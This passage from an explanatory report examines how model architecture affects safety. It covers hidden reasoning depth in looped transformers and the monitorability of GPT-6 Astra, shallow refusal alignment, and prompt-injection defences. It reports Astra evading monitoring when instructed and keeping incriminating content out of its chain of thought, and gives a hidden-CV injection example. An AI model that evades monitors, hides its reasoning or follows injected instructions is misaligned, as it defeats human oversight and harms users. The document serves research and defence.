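| Transformer with written reasoning | L(log T + log D) | 1,400 |
| Recurrent network | (L + T) log D | about 787,000 |
| Transformer with latent chain of thought | LK(log T + log D) | 14,000,000 |

An ordinary transformer stays shallow because the depth count restarts at every written token. In a recurrent network, a hidden path can run through the whole text, so depth grows in proportion to the text's length. A latent chain of thought is deeper still, because each thought passes through every layer and its result feeds into the next thought without being written out as text. If a model can also store unreadable vectors in a memory that persists between queries, its depth has no bound in terms of L, T and D.

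A looped transformer is much closer to the first row. Four loops increase the 1,400 to 5,600. Looping repeats the work on each token, but in its usual form it does not create a hidden path through the whole text.

All these figures depend on which points count as readable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest deciding this by testing whether people or monitoring programs can answer questions about the model's reasoning from the text alone, or by asking what training rewarded. If training mainly rewarded the model for imitating human writing, the text probably means what it appears to mean. Both methods involve judgement, and neither guarantees that readable text explains the reasoning. For example, a text diffusion model repeatedly revises a whole draft. It has low opaque depth if each draft counts as readable, but the drafts may not set out the reasoning as a chain of thought does.

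### Redwood's stricter definition

Sheffield, Westover and colleagues tried to remove most of this judgement by setting conditions for a readable step. The safety organisation Redwood Research published their paper, *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, in November 2026.

The first condition is that the model learned to produce output at that point by imitating material people can understand, including prose, code and images. The second is that the output consists only of tokens whose meanings come from that early training, which excludes raw vectors, invented tokens and blends of several words. The third is that developers have not changed the model so that it treats the tokens as some other kind of data. Otherwise they could train a model to encode its hidden vectors as ordinary words, which would look readable but mean something else.

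In current models, training cannot send a gradient back through a written token into the computation that produced it, because choosing a token is a discrete step with no slope. If developers replaced this step with a smooth one, training could adjust the intermediate output in tiny ways that help the next layer but mean nothing to a reader. As a further safeguard, the paper does not count such an output as readable.

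Anyone who knows the architecture, training recipe and planned use can check these conditions before training starts, without reading samples of the model's reasoning. Developers can therefore use the measure when deciding which model to build. Sheffield and colleagues suggest that companies report it.

The paper gives an approximate formula for a standard transformer with L layers, vectors of d numbers and an input of S tokens, where each logarithm is rounded up:

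depth ≈ L · (4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17)

With 60 layers, vectors of 4,096 numbers and 131,072 tokens, this gives 60 × (48 + 17 + 17) = 4,920. Running all the layers twice would give 9,840, and a latent chain of 1,000 thoughts would give 4.92 million. No open model with written reasoning exceeds 17,000. Depth in open models has grown slowly in recent years, so Sheffield and colleagues consider even a doubling through looping equivalent to years of ordinary scaling.

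Because the measure depends only on the design and the training recipe, it misses changes during training. If reinforcement learning makes a chain of thought unintelligible, its tokens still count as readable. The measure also stays the same when training teaches a model to fit several reasoning steps into one pass. A shallow model trained on the output of a deep one might pick up hidden skills without any change in its own depth.

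The measure can also give a false alarm. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has a high depth for its number of layers, but Sheffield and colleagues attribute this to a flaw in their definition, because the extra steps involve very little computation. However, they consider the high depth of Kimi K3, with its running-memory layers, somewhat concerning.

### Is looping worse than adding layers?

Raschka argues that looping adds computation before the next token just as ordinary layers do, and does not by itself suppress written reasoning. On this view, a 32-layer model looped twice should worry people no more than a 64-layer model.

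Raschka accepts that Astra reaches a given accuracy with fewer written tokens than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But larger models often write less, because a more capable model makes fewer mistakes and so has fewer to correct in writing. GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller version, used 80% more tokens than Sol for similar performance, and Raschka doubts that anyone considered Sol much less interpretable for that reason.

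Raschka's comparison holds when the two models have the same depth. Greenblatt's objection is about whether a company could increase the depth later. An ordinary model's number of layers is fixed once training begins, but a looped model's number of loops may be adjustable. Pachocki's figure would be true of a model that uses few loops today but could easily use more. Greenblatt asked whether OpenAI could run Astra at much greater depth with little or no extra training, and whether the design made more depth the natural way to improve the next model.

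Published models partly support him. Users can run Huginn with 8, 32 or 64 loops because its developers varied the number during training. Its score on a test of common sense levelled off at about eight loops, while mathematics and programming benefited from more. But Nanbeige's developers found little use for a third pass. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* (2026), a post written the day after the report, includes an AI-written survey of the research. According to this survey, some looped models became unpredictable when run with more loops than were used in training, and the largest looped model so far, with 20 billion parameters, uses only two. The number of loops can therefore be adjusted in at least one design, but the useful range may be small. OpenAI's results at a larger scale could be different.

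### What a factor of two means

OpenAI has not published GPT-4's design, so the baseline for Pachocki's comparison is unknown. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and Sheffield and colleagues think it plausible that OpenAI's later models were about as deep or somewhat shallower. If Astra is twice as deep as GPT-4 and its immediate predecessor was two thirds as deep as GPT-4, then Astra is three times as deep as its predecessor.

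It also matters whether the figure refers to one token or a whole answer. In most transformers it is the same for both, but some looped designs save memory by letting early loops for a new token read what later loops computed for previous tokens. The Huginn paper describes such a scheme. If each token gets ten loops, and its first loop can read the result of the previous token's tenth, a hidden chain of computation through 500 tokens could run for 5,000 loops, and the written words in between could be filler. There is no evidence that Astra works this way, but Pachocki did not rule it out in his short statement.

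Irving, a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute, questioned whether such limits on depth help at all. He said the experts he had asked in circuit complexity, the branch of mathematics that studies circuit depth, agreed that a limit is useful only if it is very low. He called the limit "a fake bound" if a model can do hundreds of steps between tokens.

The mathematics supports part of his argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite proofs that shallow transformers cannot solve certain problems without a chain of thought, but these proofs describe how depth must grow as inputs get longer. They do not show that a model with a depth of 11,662 cannot plan something harmful in one pass. Other researchers have picked thresholds by judgement. Fabien Roger, for example, proposed that a model relies mainly on text if no hidden path exceeds 100,000 sequential operations. By his count, one pass through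 GPT-3 takes about 400, so the model could loop 250 times and still qualify. Irving considers this far too permissive.

*How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* estimates the effect of extra depth from an earlier study that its author worked on. In that study, about 1.3 times as many layers doubled the length of the tasks that models could do without written reasoning. At that rate, doubling the depth would give 2.6 doublings (log 2 / log 1.3), or roughly a sixfold increase in task length. The author has limited confidence in the exact number and expects repeated layers to help less than new ones. Still, the estimate suggests that the effect of doubling the depth may not be small.

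In September 2026, an independent tester found a gap of about this size. The tester gave OpenAI's models random chains of arithmetic on four variables, asked for only the final value, and measured how long a chain each model could solve half the time without written reasoning. Astra managed chains about four times as long as GPT-5.6 Sol and about seven times as long as GPT-4.

Some of this came from shortcuts, because Astra could sometimes predict the result without working through every step. The tester made new versions of the test with operations whose results are harder to guess, such as swapping the values of two variables. All the models did worse, but Astra still handled chains about three times as long as any other model could.

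The tester concluded that depth, however OpenAI measures it, is a poor proxy for what a model can do without writing out its reasoning. This seems right when depths differ by no more than a factor of two. Depth limits how many sequential steps a model can do between tokens, but training determines how well it uses them, and a 2026 model has probably learned to use them better than GPT-4 did. The results therefore don't show that Pachocki's figure is wrong. Depth is more informative when it differs by a factor of hundreds, as it does between written and latent reasoning.

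### What OpenAI has disclosed since

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) acknowledges that Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information there. Astra sometimes evaded monitoring when OpenAI instructed it to. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hides messages in ordinary-looking text. The card's section on data and training does not mention looping or depth.

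OpenAI denied that Astra's design was to blame. Mills (2026), in *AI models are becoming unknowable*, reports that OpenAI disputed The Information's account and said that Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models, but that this was not intentional. According to Gizmodo, Korbak, who had by then joined OpenAI, attributed the decline to the models' greater intelligence rather than to "architecture changes".

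OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), published two months later, gives architecture a larger role. It used two rough indicators of monitorability, how much a model can do without a chain of thought and how well it can control what the chain contains. Better text prediction and "some architectural changes" improved reasoning without written steps. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase a model's control over its chain of thought. The researchers, including Pachocki, concluded that chains of thought will become harder to monitor as models become more intelligent. Their summary does not connect the architectural changes to Astra.

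OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, with the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November. Pachocki's comparison with GPT-4 covered OpenAI's frontier models as of early September, so it does not establish how deep GPT-6.2 Astra is. On 5 December, draganover's forum post *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026) still described the original Astra as "reportedly" a looped transformer, citing The Information's article.

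### Separating architecture from training

Even if Astra uses looping, its reduced monitorability could have other causes. Evidence that draganover collected links better text prediction to a greater ability to work without written reasoning, and developers can improve prediction with more data or a larger model as well as with a new design. Sheffield and colleagues think greater depth may have contributed significantly to the decline, but they call the cause unclear.

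An experiment that Raschka describes shows that training can undo an effect of a model's architecture. Researchers built a one-billion-parameter model that combines each new token with the final hidden vector from the previous token, so hidden vectors can carry information through the whole text. On mathematics problems, the model wrote shorter reasoning and was at least as accurate. Training it to follow instructions removed the tendency to write less. The experiment did not test whether the shorter reasoning was less faithful, or whether adding ordinary layers would also have shortened it.

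A better test would compare looped and conventional models with matched computation, like those in the training-cost experiments. Researchers could give both the same reasoning training, then measure how much each writes, what each can do without writing, and how often a monitor reading the text detects misbehaviour. If the looped model were harder to monitor at the same level of ability, its architecture would be the likely cause.

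## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The table below applies the counterfactual test to all six cases, changing one component at a time. "Better data" means different training text with the same architecture and objective. Several entries are judgements, because nobody has run the full experiment for them.

| Case | Component | Trigger | Would better data fix it? | Earliest point of discovery | Where the repair sits | Link to harm |
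|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glitch tokens | Tokenizer vocabulary | A rare string, sometimes by accident | Mostly | Before training, by counting each token in the training text | Between tokenizer and model | Moderate: unsafe answers in tests, mainly wrong answers in ordinary use |
| Repeated words | Softmax attention, with position marked only in queries and keys | Hundreds or thousands of copies of one word | No, though training can delay it | Before training, by proof | Activations inside the model | Moderate: ChatGPT printed memorised text |
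| Long inputs | Softmax attention, perhaps position encoding | Harmless text around a harmful passage | Partly | Before training in outline, but the size of the loss only by testing | Division of the input, or attention scores | Strong in tests: guardrails missed most unsafe passages |
| Rounding and overflow | Number format, together with serving software | Near-tied tokens and a change of batch or hardware | Slightly | Often only in deployment | Number format or kernels | Weak: refusals rarely change |
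| Mixture-of-experts routing | Router and expert capacity | A disguised request, or other users' text in the batch | Partly for the router, not for capacity | Capacity before training, reliance on routing from the weights | Safety training or the capacity setting | Moderate, in experiments only |
| Recurrent depth | Repeated layers | None, since it affects every token | Unknown | Before training, by calculating the depth | Choice of design | Indirect: reasoning may become harder to monitor |

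The repeated-word failure has the clearest architectural cause, since no training can remove the limit behind it. It is not the most harmful failure, though, because ordinary users seldom type a word a thousand times. Guardrails miss far more on long documents, which people submit every day. Training matters a great deal there, since guardrails with the same architecture differed threefold. Developers would therefore probably be wrong to repair the most purely architectural faults first.

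In most of the cases, developers could have foreseen from the design alone that a failure was possible, but not how large it would be. For example, the same theorem about repeated words covers LLaMA 1 and Llama 3, but Llama 3 withstood far more repeats. The faults at OpenAI and Anthropic were even harder to foresee because they appeared only in certain server configurations.

### Patterns across the cases

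Several faults arose from the interaction of two parts that each worked as intended. Glitch tokens come from a mismatch between the text used to build the tokenizer and the text used to train the model, the Claude fault came partly from a mismatch of number formats, and the competition for experts comes from the way servers batch requests. Testing each part separately would miss all of these faults. They are also fairly easy to repair, because a developer can usually change how the parts connect without retraining the model.

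The requirement that attention weights sum to one contributes to attention sinks, the repeated-word failure and the dilution of harmful passages in long inputs. The same fix does not work for all three. For example, a gate on each head's output nearly removes the sink but does not affect the averaging of identical words. Limited places in an expert create a similar conflict, because a place taken by one token is unavailable to others.

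Other failures occur when an input takes part of the model outside the range covered in training. The input can use an embedding row that was unused in training, produce a rotation angle larger than any in training, or be much longer than a guardrail's training examples. More varied data would help in all these cases, but the model's design determines which inputs fall outside the range. A higher base for the rotary encoding, for example, keeps more distant positions within the angles covered in training.

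Recurrent depth does not fit these patterns well, since nothing malfunctions. It belongs with the other cases mainly because developers decide on it when they choose the model's design.

### Refusals in the first words of an answer

Qi and colleagues showed in 2024 that safety training changes a model's behavior mainly over the first few tokens of a reply. A model that is made to begin by complying will often continue to comply. Since language models write from left to right, this could look like a consequence of their design.

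Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, blame the training objective, which adds up the error at every position of the answer:

L = −Σₜ log P(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Here x is the request and yₜ is the token at position t. They argue that the gradient weakens at later positions because later tokens depend on more context, which dilutes the signal, and because early tokens influence every later prediction. The weights that affect early tokens therefore receive corrections from many terms of the sum, while a late token contributes only its own term.

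The measurements from Llama 3.1 8B fit this pattern but do not establish its cause. The KL divergence between the safety-trained and original models (a measure of how far two sets of probabilities differ, with zero meaning no difference) fell from about 1.8 at the start of an answer to about 0.5 later on, which shows where in the answer safety training changed the model most. The explanation also has a weakness, because every position in a transformer passes through the same number of layers, so a late token is no further from its own error term than an early one. And if the objective always neglected late positions, models should be bad at predicting the later parts of any text, but they usually predict them better than the earlier parts.

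*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes autoregressive consistency, a language model's tendency to continue a sentence as it began. Models acquire this tendency by training on plenty of text that follows the same pattern. Even a model without safety training can therefore finish a refusal that begins "Sorry, I cannot", which leaves safety training with little to correct after the opening words.

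If a model gives the correct next token a probability p, training raises that token's score in proportion to 1 − p. Suppose the original model gives "Sorry" a probability of 0.10 as the first word of its reply, and a later word of the refusal 0.98. The increases are proportional to 0.90 for the first word and 0.02 for the later one, a ratio of 45 to 1.

Lyu and colleagues turn this into a theorem. Let ε be the largest gap between the probability of the correct token and 1 after some position in the answer. They show that the matrix A, which describes how the probabilities respond to changes in the scores, then satisfies

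‖A‖² < 2ε

where ‖A‖² is the sum of its squared entries. When ε is small, training can barely move the later probabilities, provided the total amount of training stays within a limit that the theorem sets.

Real models fall well short of this condition. In Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, the average probability of the next token rose sharply after the first few positions, but Lyu and colleagues describe values around 0.5 as already high for open-ended text. With ε = 0.5 the bound is 1, and ‖A‖² is below 1 for any set of probabilities, so the inequality rules nothing out. Many individual tokens can still be nearly certain despite such an average, and the theorem may apply well enough to those. The argument still explains the general tendency more convincingly than one based on position alone.

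If models simply continue whatever they have begun, a harmful turn in the middle of a refusal should be about as dangerous as a harmful opening. Lyu and colleagues tested this by further training Llama 2 7B Chat on three kinds of example and measuring how often it then continued with harmful text. The ranges cover harmful passages of 25 to 100 tokens.

| Further training on | Harmful turn within a refusal | Harmful opening |
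|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals | 76.6–85.8% | 75.3–84.3% |
| Recovery from harmful openings | 18.4–34.3% | 3.8–20.9% |
| Recovery from harmful turns at any point | 2.7–5.9% | 6.5–21.2% |

All three versions have the same architecture and learn by predicting the next token of a refusal. They differ only in their training examples, which account for a drop from around 80% to below 6%. By the counterfactual test, the choice of examples is therefore the most direct cause. Bach and colleagues also reduced the fault through training, by adding a penalty on tokens to which the original model gives a higher probability than the safety-trained one does. Harmful answers after a harmful opening fell from 23.0% to 0.5% in Llama 2 7B, but only from 85.9% to 44.3% in Qwen2.5 7B.

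The 2025 account attributes the problem to the objective, and the 2026 account attributes it to that objective combined with what the model had already learned from ordinary text. Neither identifies a faulty component of the transformer. Any system that learned to write one token at a time would presumably have the same problem, however its layers were designed.

The architecture does not tie refusals to the first few words of a response. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes a model trained to write a short assessment of the request, then a decision, and then its answer. The difference between this model and its counterpart without safety training was spread over the assessment and peaked near the decision.

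*Safe Transformer* (Feng, Gambardella and colleagues, 2026) describes an architectural remedy, a module inserted halfway up a one-billion-parameter Llama model. The module classifies the request as safe or unsafe, stores the result in a single bit, and feeds that bit into the upper layers at every token of the answer, so a refusal no longer depends on how the answer began. In tests, 0% to 0.7% of attacks succeeded.

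With the new design, the model gave helpful replies to only about 32% of harmless prompts, compared with 94.8% for the original. When Feng and colleagues set the bit to "safe" by hand, the figure returned to 95.2%, so the model responds correctly to the bit and the classifier that sets it is at fault. The new design changed where the decision takes effect, but the quality of the decision still depended on training. The module's success also does not show that its absence caused the original problem.

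### Instructions and data in one stream

Prompt injection is more plausibly caused by architecture. In the indirect form, someone hides an instruction in a document, and a model that was only supposed to read the document follows the instruction. For example, a job applicant might put invisible text in a CV instructing the recruiter's AI system to approve the application.

In December 2025 David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compared prompt injection with an older attack on databases in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. A database can receive commands separately from a user's text, which prevents it from running the text as a command. A language model receives commands and text as one sequence of tokens and predicts the next token. David C describes training a model to prioritize real instructions as an attempt to add a distinction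 that the underlying technology lacks. He thinks prompt injection may never be fully preventable, and recommends using ordinary software to limit what the model can do. For example, he suggests that a model reading someone's text should have no more privileges than that person.

Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, offer a proof of a similar claim. Part of it concerns how well anyone could tell from a model's internal vectors whether a piece of text came from a trusted source. If trusted and untrusted text are equally common, the lowest possible error rate is

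½(1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, runs from 0 when the two kinds of text produce identical distributions of vectors to 1 when the distributions never overlap. At a distance of 0.98, the best possible guess is wrong 1% of the time.

The word "the" has the same embedding in an instruction and in a document, so the distributions of instruction and document vectors must overlap at the input. Pant and colleagues assume, but do not prove, that they also overlap in later layers, where the vectors reflect context too. They conclude that no training can guarantee that a model's refusals and permissions never change when somebody merely rewords or re-encodes untrusted text. A model without that guarantee could still resist nearly every attack. They exempt designs that process instructions and documents separately or block attention between them, and systems in which outside software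 makes the final decision.

Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025) tested a much lighter form of separation in *ASIDE*. Their design rotates the embeddings of data by 90 degrees and leaves those of instructions unchanged. Each pair of numbers (a, b) in a data embedding becomes (−b, a), so "the" in a document gets a different vector from "the" in an instruction. The surrounding software has to label text as instructions or data, and an attacker cannot change that label through the wording of the text.

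The experiment is close to ideal for tracing a cause, because Zverev and colleagues trained six models of 7 to 13 billion parameters both ways on the same 51,800 examples, none of which contained attacks. The standard versions also got markers around the data and a prompt explaining which part was which. The researchers then placed unrelated instructions in either the instruction part or the data part, and scored each model on obeying only those in the instruction part. ASIDE raised this score by 12.3 to 44.1 percentage points. The next table gives the average percentage of indirect injections that succeeded.

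| Benchmark | Standard design | ASIDE |
|---|---|---|
| BIPIA, text tasks | 14.7 | 4.9 |
| BIPIA, code tasks | 15.3 | 8.8 |
| StruQ, in-distribution | 45.6 | 28.1 |
| StruQ, out-of-distribution | 45 | 36 |

The averages do not show how much the models differed. In the last row, Qwen3 8B improved from 45.3% to 7.6% and Mistral 7B from 24.3% to 10.8%. The average for the other four models hardly changed, from about 50% to 49%, and Llama 2 7B got slightly worse. All the tests used a single exchange, so they do not cover long conversations.

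A model can evidently represent the difference between instructions and data and still follow injected instructions. Zverev and colleagues trained simple classifiers to tell the two apart from the internal vectors of Llama 3.1 8B. With ASIDE, the classifiers were 100% accurate from the start, while in the standard model they became reliable only after several layers. Yet the ASIDE version still followed 41.3% of the injections in the in-distribution StruQ test. The model also has to learn to act on the distinction, which depends on training.

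Training a model against prompt injection can greatly reduce successful attacks without adding any components. SecAlign trains a model to prefer answers that ignore injected instructions. *Origin Is All You Need* (Zhang, Huang and Gu, 2026) tested it on Llama 3 8B with four sets of attacks. Without a defence, between 17.2% and 32.5% of attacks succeeded, depending on the set. With SecAlign, 0.0% succeeded on two sets, 2.0% on another and 6.9% on the last. These reductions are proportionally larger than ASIDE's averages, but ASIDE was trained without attack examples and was evaluated on different tests.

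Zhang and colleagues also built an architectural defence of their own, and compared it with a model fine-tuned on the same attack examples but without the new parts. Their design labels each token with its source and adds a learned number to the attention score, depending on the sources of the two tokens involved:

score = qᵢ·kⱼ / √d + B(rᵢ, rⱼ)

Here rᵢ and rⱼ are the source labels. B is strongly negative when the model's own answer attends to untrusted text. For example, a B of −10 reduces that text's attention weight relative to the rest by a factor of about 22,000.

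Both versions let through fewer than 1% of attacks like those in training. On one unfamiliar set of attacks, the version without the new parts let through 2.3% in Llama 3 8B, 3.7% in Qwen2.5 7B and 17.8% in Mistral 7B, while the version with them let through at most 0.03%. Under one attack optimised against the finished Llama model, the rates were 19.7% without the new parts and less than 2% with them. Training alone had taught the models to resist familiar attacks, and the architecture extended that resistance to other attacks.

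This defence works by nearly hiding untrusted text from the model, including any legitimate text with the same label. The labels in the experiment were also unusually helpful, because the training examples marked only the injected passage as untrusted and the surrounding document as trusted. A real application can generally identify a document as external, but not which sentence in it is the attack. If the unfamiliar tests used labels in the same way, the near-zero figures overstate what the design could do for an assistant that has to use the documents it receives.

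The architecture therefore does lack a boundary, and David C is right that training does not create one. But training influences how often injections succeed at least as much as the design does.

### Is "architectural failure" an empty category?

Someone could accept all of this evidence and still reject the category. Training produces the weights W from the architecture A, the data D and the objective O, and the output for an input x depends on the architecture again:

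W = T(A, D, O)

output = F(x, A, W)

Every output depends on the architecture, the training data and the objective together. On this view, no specific share of a failure comes from the architecture, just as no specific share of a rectangle's area comes from its width.

The experiment by Zhang and colleagues supports the objection. On familiar attacks, Llama 3 8B followed 32.50% of injected instructions with no defence, 0.80% after ordinary fine-tuning, and 0.69% after fine-tuning with the new components. By that comparison, the architecture contributed about a tenth of a percentage point. But when the researchers switched off the attention term B in the finished model, the rate rose to 72.04%, which would put the architecture's contribution at more than 71 points. Both calculations are correct, but they differ because the model had learned to rely on the new term. The term's effect therefore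 depends on the training around it, and its share can't be expressed as a single number.

The objection rules out assigning each cause a share of a failure. The causes can still be distinguished, just as changing a rectangle's width and changing its length have different results. Fine-tuning and the new attention term worked equally well against familiar attacks, but their results differed widely on unfamiliar ones (for example, 17.8% and 0.03% for Mistral). The difference is even greater for repeated words, because further training can at most postpone the failure.

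Glitch tokens are a harder case for this reply. Changing either the tokenizer or the training text would prevent most of them, so calling them architectural is partly a matter of convention. The fixes still differ in practice, because new training text requires retraining the model, while a substitution table works on a finished one. Whether a failure is architectural also depends on which alternative the model is compared with. The attention sink is architectural compared with sigmoid attention, but hardly so compared with another softmax model trained differently. A claim that a failure comes from architecture is useful if it specifies the component, the replacement and the inputs on which the replacement would do better. The objection is fair against claims that leave out these details.

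### Why released models cannot settle the question

*What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (January 2026) made an unusually large comparison of finished models, with 4.6 million queries across 32 open models from 13 families. The three safest were gpt-oss-20b, a reasoning version of Qwen3-Next, and gpt-oss-120b.

Besides sharing a mixture-of-experts design, all three models reason before answering. Two come from the same company, which presumably gave them similar safety training, and those two also have the learned sink term in their attention. The comparison cannot show which of these features, if any, made the models safer. Some results also count against the mixture-of-experts design as the explanation. The 12- and 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 models, which have no router, were safer than Qwen3-235B-A22B, a far larger mixture of experts.

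Safety differed just as much between models with the same architecture. DeepSeek trained a version of Llama 3.1 70B on reasoning examples from its own R1 model. In one attack test, that training raised the share of unsafe responses from 7.9% to 58.6%, although the layers, attention and tokenizer stayed the same. The instruction-following and reasoning versions of Qwen3-Next, which start from the same base model, also differed widely in safety. Because training alone can change safety this much, a safety gap between two models with different architectures is weak evidence that the architecture caused it.

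The scoring makes the ranking even harder to interpret. For each benchmark, the researchers used a model's worst result across several attack settings. They tested models that have fast and slow reasoning modes in both, which gave those models about twice as many chances to do badly. Using the worst result is a reasonable way to estimate the worst case for a user, but it makes a model's rank depend partly on how many modes it offers.

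The 32 models come from 13 families, so they amount to something closer to 13 observations than 32, and the families differ in far more than 13 ways. Adding more models would not isolate the effect of architecture if each developer kept changing the design, the data and the safety training together. A single pair of models that differ in one component, such as the gated and ungated models that Qiu and colleagues released, would be more informative.

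## Whether safety cases should cover architecture

A safety case sets out a developer's reasons for believing a model is safe. The developer needs good reasons before releasing the model, but doesn't need to know how much each cause contributes to its failures. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, the UK nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind now include them in their safety policies. Most safety cases proposed for advanced AI rely on tests of the finished model and pay little attention to how its developers designed it.

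### Claims, arguments, evidence and doubts

A safety case starts with a broad claim and divides it into narrower ones until evidence can support each of them. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a broad claim that deploying the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Two of the narrower claims are that the system would not make attackers more effective at conventional attacks, even without safeguards, and that it poses no risk of new kinds of attack. The evidence might be the model's results on hacking tests. The safety case also includes an argument for why that evidence supports the claim, for instance why a model that fails the tests could not help a real attacker.

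A defeater is a reason to doubt some part of the case, such as the possibility that testers did not bring out the model's full ability. The developer can refute a defeater with more evidence, or change the system or the case to remove it. Barrett and colleagues recommend that outsiders also look for defeaters, because developers have blind spots about their own systems.

They also tried to calculate how much confidence a case deserves, using a method from safety engineering called Assurance 2.0. If a claim needs n parts to be true, and pᵢ is the confidence in part i, the method offers two estimates:

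product: p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

sum of doubts: 1 − Σᵢ (1 − pᵢ)

A seven-part fragment of the cyber case required 99.3% confidence in each part to reach 95% confidence overall. Barrett and colleagues doubt that developers could be that confident, especially in judgements about future events. A case with several independent arguments for the same claim might do better, since the others could still support the claim if one failed.

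Proposed safety cases for advanced AI use three main types of argument. An inability argument is that the system cannot do the dangerous task. A control argument is that safeguards would prevent harm even if the system can do the task. A trustworthiness argument is that the system could cause harm but will not.

### A missing premise about the design

Suppose a developer argues that its model cannot help with conventional cyberattacks:

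1. The tested model failed nearly all of a representative set of hacking tasks.
2. A model that fails these tasks cannot give attackers useful help.
3. Therefore, the deployed model cannot give attackers useful help.

The conclusion does not follow, because the first premise is about the tested model and the conclusion is about the deployed one, which has the same weights but a different architecture or different settings. The argument also needs the premise that the deployed version is no more capable than the tested version.

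Two versions of a model can have identical weights and still differ in ability. Huginn, the looped research model, did better at mathematics and programming when it ran more loops, so a test with 8 loops could underestimate what it can do with 64. In the experiments on sharing experts, tightly limiting how many experts the system loaded roughly halved a model's average score. If a developer tested a model under that limit and deployed it without one, the tests would measure a much weaker system than the one deployed. Neither experiment involved hacking, so they show how the premise could fail but not that it has failed in a real safety case.

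An inability argument still holds if the deployed version of a model is less capable than the tested one, but a trustworthiness argument may not, because the change that made the model less capable can also weaken its refusals.

| Type of argument | Assumption about the design | How the assumption could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | The deployed version is no more capable than the tested one | Huginn became better at mathematics with more loops |
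| Control | The safeguards work on the inputs users actually send | Guardrails caught far fewer unsafe passages in long text |
| Trustworthiness | Behaviour in tests carries over to the deployed settings | Storing attention keys and values in 2 bits turned most refusals into compliance in five models |

Once the developer writes the premise down, others can challenge it. The developer could run the tests with the deployed settings, or with the most capable settings anyone could switch on. If it did neither and was only 90% confident in the premise, adding the premise to the seven-part cyber case as an eighth part would lower overall confidence from about 95% to 86%, because the original calculation left out the risk that the premise is false.

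### What safety engineering would add

*Clear, Compelling Arguments*, published in March 2026, criticises AI safety cases for starting too late. Feakins, Habli and Morgan argue that these cases typically treat a system as safe because its developer tested it and found no serious problem. Aircraft makers test engines against bird strikes, but they also rely on decisions they made throughout the design. The paper proposes that AI developers begin the safety case when development begins. Managers would then consider a new architecture's risks before building it, for example when a design performs better but makes the chain of thought harder to read.

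Safety engineers first try to eliminate a hazard, and reduce its likelihood or severity only if that fails. This order suits some architectural faults. For example, removing the capacity limit on experts in a mixture-of-experts model eliminates the competition between users' requests, while randomising the order of the requests does not.

The comparison with aircraft has limits, since engineers can calculate much of a wing's behavior before it is built, but nobody could have calculated from a guardrail's design how many unsafe passages it would miss in a long document. Feakins and colleagues accept that many quantitative methods may not transfer to AI. Their worked example covers dangerous weapons knowledge and deceptive models, not tokenizers or number formats. They make a good case for considering design early, but they do not show that doing so would replace much testing.

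Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, identifies a related gap. The safety policies of AI companies mention workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts as ways to identify hazards, but no systematic method. Mylius proposes Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which aviation and other high-hazard industries already use. It has four stages:

1. List the losses that people want to avoid, and the hazards, which are states of the system that would lead to a loss under the worst conditions.
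2. Map who or what controls each process, and what feedback they receive.
3. For each control action, ask how it could be unsafe.
4. Work out what could cause each unsafe action.

In the third stage, analysts consider whether harm could result if the action does not happen, is wrong, comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or lasts too long or stops too soon. For example, a program might block any reply that a guardrail gives a high harm score. The program could let a dangerous reply through or block urgent medical advice. It could also act only after the user has read most of the text, or stop checking halfway through a long answer.

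Possible causes of the failure to block include an overflow that turned the score into NaN and dilution by harmless text. Working back from the harm in this way leads to the number format and the attention mechanism, which would probably never appear on a list of dangerous capabilities.

The method need not take much staff time. Mylius describes a Google pilot in which two engineers worked part-time for five months on the reliability of a service. Google concluded that doing the analysis at the outset would probably have prevented at least four major incidents.

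STPA works best for faults that arise between parts of a system, including several at OpenAI and Anthropic. Mylius applies it to the system around a model and treats the model's inner workings as a separate subject. STPA also depends on what the analysts know. An analyst who doesn't know how computers compare NaN with ordinary numbers could complete all four stages and miss the resulting fault.

### What companies disclose

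Company documents vary in how much they reveal about architecture. OpenAI's card for its open gpt-oss models describes the learned sink term in their attention, and DeepSeek's report on V4 describes the kernels that make the model's output independent of batch size. The section on data and training in OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra does not mention looping or depth.

A company loses little by describing the design of a model whose weights anyone can download, since outsiders could work out most of it themselves. A safety case depends more on what the company chooses to disclose when the public can inspect less of the model.

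### What EU law requires

Annex XI of the European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document the architecture, the number of parameters, and the key design choices, "including the rationale and assumptions made". For the most capable models, which the law treats as posing systemic risk, developers must also describe, where applicable, how the software components feed into one another. Annex XII requires developers to tell companies that build on their models about the architecture and number of parameters.

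The wording about assumptions could cover much of what a safety case needs. The required level of detail is less clear, because the documentation only has to suit the model's size and risk. The EU's *Model Documentation Form* recommends about 20 words on the architecture and gives "a transformer architecture" as an example, which fits both GPT-2 and Llama 3. The form allows 100 words for the model's design specifications and 400 for the training process.

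The form comes from the EU's code of practice, a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the law. Another part of the code, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, applies only to models with systemic risk and asks for more. Before releasing such a model, a company agrees to write a report for the EU's AI Office that covers, among other things:

- the architecture in outline, and how it differs from the company's other models
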